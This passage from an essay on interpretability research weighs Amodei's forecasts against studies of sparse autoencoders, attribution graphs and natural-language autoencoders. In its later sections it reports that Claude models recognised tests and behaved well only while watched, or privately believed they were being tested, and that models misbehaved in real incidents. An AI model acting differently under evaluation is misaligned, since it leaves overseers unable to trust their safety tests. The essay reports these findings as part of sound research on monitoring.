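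Steering doesn't require an SAE either. Other researchers had already steered language models with directions computed by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for another. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with steering by their features in seven cases, using only one or two examples of each kind of text. It worked as well in two cases and failed in five, but they said it might match or beat features if given more examples.

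Later work at Anthropic showed that a feature's label can reveal little about its effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May describes two features, from a relative of the SAE, that are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Judging by their labels, both mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing, apparently because that feature deals with the numerical codes for colours. The researchers made ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to work out which one in each group would steer the model. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last). Given only the text that activated each feature, it scored 0.457, when guessing would give about 0.5. The score improved to 0.381 when it was given information about which later features each one was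 connected to.

### The tests the essay leaves out

In the two months before Amodei's essay, two studies tested SAE features on a practical task, classifying text from a model's activations, and both had disappointing results. The established tool for this task is a linear probe, which learns one direction from labelled examples.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been among the technique's main backers. In a 2024 progress update, the team listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported trying to use SAEs to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of the company's models. They trained classifiers on one set of requests and tested them on another, which included some requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training set. They had expected SAEs to do well on this test, since a classifier built on a few meaningful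 features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

The opposite happened. A linear probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on the new requests. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's rebuilt vectors than on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs.

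Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had already run a broader test on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of standard methods and then from the same set with SAE classifiers added. Adding SAE classifiers did not consistently improve results, even when there were few examples or one class was much rarer than the other. SAE classifiers also did no better than a standard one when many labels were wrong, and they did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

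In an informal summary, Kantamneni and Engels said that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare against. For example, when SAE classifiers could use every token of a text, they beat the standard methods on 19.6% of the data sets, up from 2.2%. But the standard methods had been using only the last token. Once they could use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

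The two studies are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, and that failure at this task therefore reveals little about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. Smith and colleagues considered their own result too weak to justify a change of direction by itself. They were also reacting to negative results from other groups and to known flaws in SAEs.

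None of this contradicts Amodei's account of what Anthropic found, but it bears on his forecast of reliable diagnosis, since spotting a harmful request is a simple case of diagnosis. He mentions the exercise with the planted fault but not these tests, in which a method that needed fewer resources did better.

### Looking for the unexpected

Supporters of SAEs reasonably reply that a linear probe can find only what someone has already thought to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), published two months after the essay, argues this at length. It accepts that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts but recommends them for discovering unknown ones, such as a hidden bias in a model or an unsuspected predictor of illness.

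For example, in the Sonnet study, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. When they looked at which features were active just before the reply, they noticed one for inner conflict, which they might not have thought to look for. Setting this feature to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Smith and colleagues similarly learned from an SAE feature for question marks that only the harmless requests in their data included questions, so a classifier could have relied on punctuation rather than content. Kantamneni and Engels found that ordinary probes could expose similar faults in data, though they admitted that SAEs made this considerably easier.

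SAEs have remained in use mainly for this kind of exploration. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who heads the DeepMind team, explains its move from trying to understand models completely towards methods it can test on practical safety tasks. Other companies still train SAEs. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a set for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and used some of the features to make the models refuse requests.

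Anthropic researchers start from conversations in which a model behaved worryingly and look for features that were active, such as those for distress or for recognising a test. They can then monitor other conversations for the same features. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, this is still unwieldy, because even a short conversation can produce thousands of activations, many of them only about grammar or particular words. One remedy Anthropic is testing is to average the activations over a whole message before training the SAE. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the resulting features as a description of a message 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying which of ten messages they came from, with 74% correct against 95% for ordinary SAE features.

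## Circuits, attribution graphs and the claim of a breakthrough

A sparse autoencoder identifies the features active in a model, but not how one feature leads to another. On 27 March 2025, four weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic published two papers about those connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained a method for finding them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. All the examples in Amodei's paragraph on circuits come from this second paper.

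### How to draw an attribution graph

In a language model, layers of attention heads alternate with layers of neurons that process each token's vector separately. Because most neurons are polysemantic, the method replaces them with features and traces how those features influence one another on a single prompt.

1. **Train a stand-in for the neurons.** Unlike an SAE, which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes in what a layer of neurons takes in and predicts what the layer will put out, so it can do the neurons' job. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The one for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers. The model with these features in place of its neurons is the replacement model.
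2. **Keep the attention patterns fixed.** The researchers run the real model on the prompt, record which tokens each attention head draws on, and impose the same pattern on the replacement model.
3. **Add error nodes.** Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real neurons, they add the difference back in. Nobody can interpret these error nodes, but they show how much the features have missed.
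4. **Draw the graph.** Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The number on each arrow is the activation of the node it starts from multiplied by the strength of the connection. The arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
5. **Prune and group.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers sort those with related meanings into groups by hand.
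6. **Test the result on the real model.** They raise or lower a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the effects match the graph.

The mathematics of the first step is close to that of an SAE. At layer 3, for example, the features' activations are a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃), where x₃ is the vector, E₃ holds the encoder's weights and JumpReLU outputs zero for anything below a threshold. The predicted output of that layer's neurons is ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃, where D₁₃ holds the directions that features at layer 1 write to layer 3. Training minimises the squared error at every layer plus a penalty of λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ) for each feature, where λ and c are constants and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all the feature's output directions taken together. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty in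 the Sonnet study kept growing with activation, which caused shrinkage.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well a replacement model imitates the original, a small research model with 18 layers. Without error nodes or attention patterns borrowed from the original, their largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded the easiest prompts, those on which the original was at least 80% confident.

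With the error nodes and the fixed attention, the output matches exactly, but only because the researchers have put back whatever was missing. It may still come from a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a single point, where the approximation can be perfect at the point and wrong elsewhere. This is why they need the last step. But the way they intervene guarantees that features in the earlier layers respond as the graph predicts, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

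The core logic of attribution graphs comes from earlier work by Dunefsky and others, which Ameisen and colleagues extended to cross-layer transcoders. Amodei acknowledges parallel work on SAEs but does not credit others' work on circuits.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. They found evidence of both.

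In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas group both promote the answer "Austin", partly through a further group labelled "say Austin". But the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which bypass Texas.

To illustrate how the routes combine with invented numbers, suppose Dallas has an activation of 4, Texas has half the activation of Dallas (or zero if that is negative), and "say a capital" stays at 3. The score for Austin is twice the Texas activation, plus the "say a capital" activation, plus half the Dallas activation, plus 1 from an error node. The score for Sacramento is twice the California activation plus the "say a capital" activation.

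| Change to the model | Dallas | Texas | California | Score for Austin | Score for Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Inhibit Dallas | −4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Switch Texas off | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Swap Texas for California | 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The real experiments followed the same pattern. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

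To test the Texas step, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which features represented California. Then they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They also tried features for places outside the United States, some of which had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

The swap is good evidence that the model has a step for the state, since an answer memorised for Dallas alone should not change to Sacramento. It doesn't prove that Claude needs this step to get Austin right. To inhibit features, the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is more drastic than switching them off. In the invented example, Austin still wins 6 to 3 when Texas is only switched off, partly because of the shortcut from Dallas.

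Amodei describes the two steps correctly but leaves out the shortcut, so the model seems to reach its answer by reasoning alone. He also says that a "located within" circuit causes Dallas to trigger Texas. Such a circuit would handle the relation between any city and the larger place containing it. Lindsey and colleagues summarise the path as Dallas to Texas, then Texas and "capital" to Austin, and their swaps changed the place but not the relation. "Located within" therefore appears to be Amodei's own name for the first step, and it makes that step sound more general than these experiments established.

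### Rhymes and languages

Amodei's other two examples are also accurate but brief. In the poetry example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Claude ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". In a separate test on 25 poems, they injected the feature for a word of their choice, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

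The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words. Amodei's claim that circuits show "how it plans ahead for rhymes" is fair if it isn't taken to mean that Claude always does so.

In the language example, the researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. Here they did isolate a relation, by replacing the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt. Claude then produced a suitable synonym in each language. English still had a special status, because the shared features for large size often had stronger direct connections to English words.

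In this case, the graph also could not account for one crucial link, from "antonym" to "large". The link seemed to work by changing which tokens the attention heads drew on, and the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of "counterexample" to their approach.

### "On the verge of cracking interpretability"

Amodei writes that recent progress, especially on circuits, has made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He was also encouraged by the exercise in which teams at Anthropic looked for a planted fault.

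Lindsey and colleagues were much more cautious. They estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and warned that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. On safety, they saw a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that mattered. They would treat a failure to find problems as only modest evidence that a model was safe. They also expected better tools to replace cross-layer transcoders.

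These statements don't strictly contradict Amodei's, because the researchers were assessing a method as it stood and he was predicting where the field would go. He also calls the remaining task "Herculean". But he left out the success rate, which was available to him and would have made "on the verge" harder to believe.

Amodei admits that Anthropic has found only a few circuits, all by hand, out of the millions he expects. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person can usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. At that speed, a million circuits would take one person roughly 500 to 1,000 years of full-time work. His plan therefore depends on automation, which he says Anthropic is working on.

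Amodei's claim that "one year ago" nobody could trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts is fairly accurate for Anthropic's published work. The study of Claude 3 Sonnet came out 11 months before the essay, and the circuit papers four weeks before it. The claim is too strong for the whole field, because researchers had already traced induction heads in 2021, and Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence of multi-step reasoning inside language models. The new achievement was following such steps through readable features in a commercial model. The second half of the claim, "today we can", was true for about one prompt in four.

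### Tests by other researchers

The Dallas finding has held up well. According to *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating the interpretation of attribution graphs, Arora and others found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and they too interpreted their graphs by hand. *ADAG* used a set of questions about capitals to test software that sorts the contents of a graph into 64 groups and describes each one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used the same sentence about Dallas with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with a public transcoder of about 2.5 million features. In its method, a language model writes four or five variations on the prompt that name other places, to help identify what the features represent.

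Both projects reduce the manual work that Amodei mentions, and the agreement between models from different companies makes it unlikely that the two-step circuit is specific to Claude. But prompts about capitals are among the easiest cases for the method, so success on them is little evidence that it would work on the three-quarters of prompts for which Anthropic's researchers got no satisfying answer.

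### Nanda's reply and DeepMind's change of direction

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to the essay in May 2025. He doubted that current research, in interpretability or anything else, would lead to highly reliable ways of checking whether a superintelligent system is safe. Researchers can miss features or misunderstand them, and he thought it would be especially hard to prove that a model has no mechanism for deception. Nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%. He recommended treating interpretability as one imperfect layer of defence among several, including reading the model's written reasoning.

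Nanda originally set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After reading the essay more closely, he added a correction saying that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim. He also acknowledged that he used to believe it himself.

Nanda and Amodei still disagree about how reliable interpretability can become, though they may have different standards in mind. Nanda tentatively defined high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, while Amodei gives no figure. Nanda also said he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve, which is what Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would provide.

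Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda later in 2025, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". On 1 December, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team had turned from seeking complete explanations to practical work. Their disappointing work on SAEs had convinced them that researchers easily fool themselves about progress unless they measure it on a practical task. They did not rule out that more ambitious goals might succeed with time and investment.

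Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% in tests before its release, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's team found a direction associated with this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This required a usable direction but not a full account of the circuits involved. Nanda said in a talk that the case had influenced his thinking.

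### Anthropic's turn towards text

Anthropic's own team moved the same way over the following year. One reason Lindsey gave in December 2026 was that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and someone had to find out why. Another was that models were getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers could learn less by reading it. He also said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text was going well.

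*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for this, built from two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the second to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate rebuild, so the description has to contain useful information. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

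Natural language autoencoders are appealing because they conveniently describe a model's vectors in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that tools such as SAEs and attribution graphs taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". However, nothing in the new method's training directly rewards a description for being true, and the researchers had to confirm their findings by other means. A description of one vector also doesn't explain how the model arrived at it, which attribution graphs are meant to do.

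Lindsey reported that tools of this kind are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in everyday use, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. He wrote this less than a month before 2027, Amodei's target year.

Some researchers still hope to understand networks completely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original car circuit and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition, including the neuron for cat faces and cars. He blames the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer mostly on flaws in the network's architecture. When the architecture has ordinary improvements but the size and training data stay the same, he finds at least 99% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He believes, as a working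 hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models too. If he is right, they could trace circuits through a model's own neurons without a replacement model.
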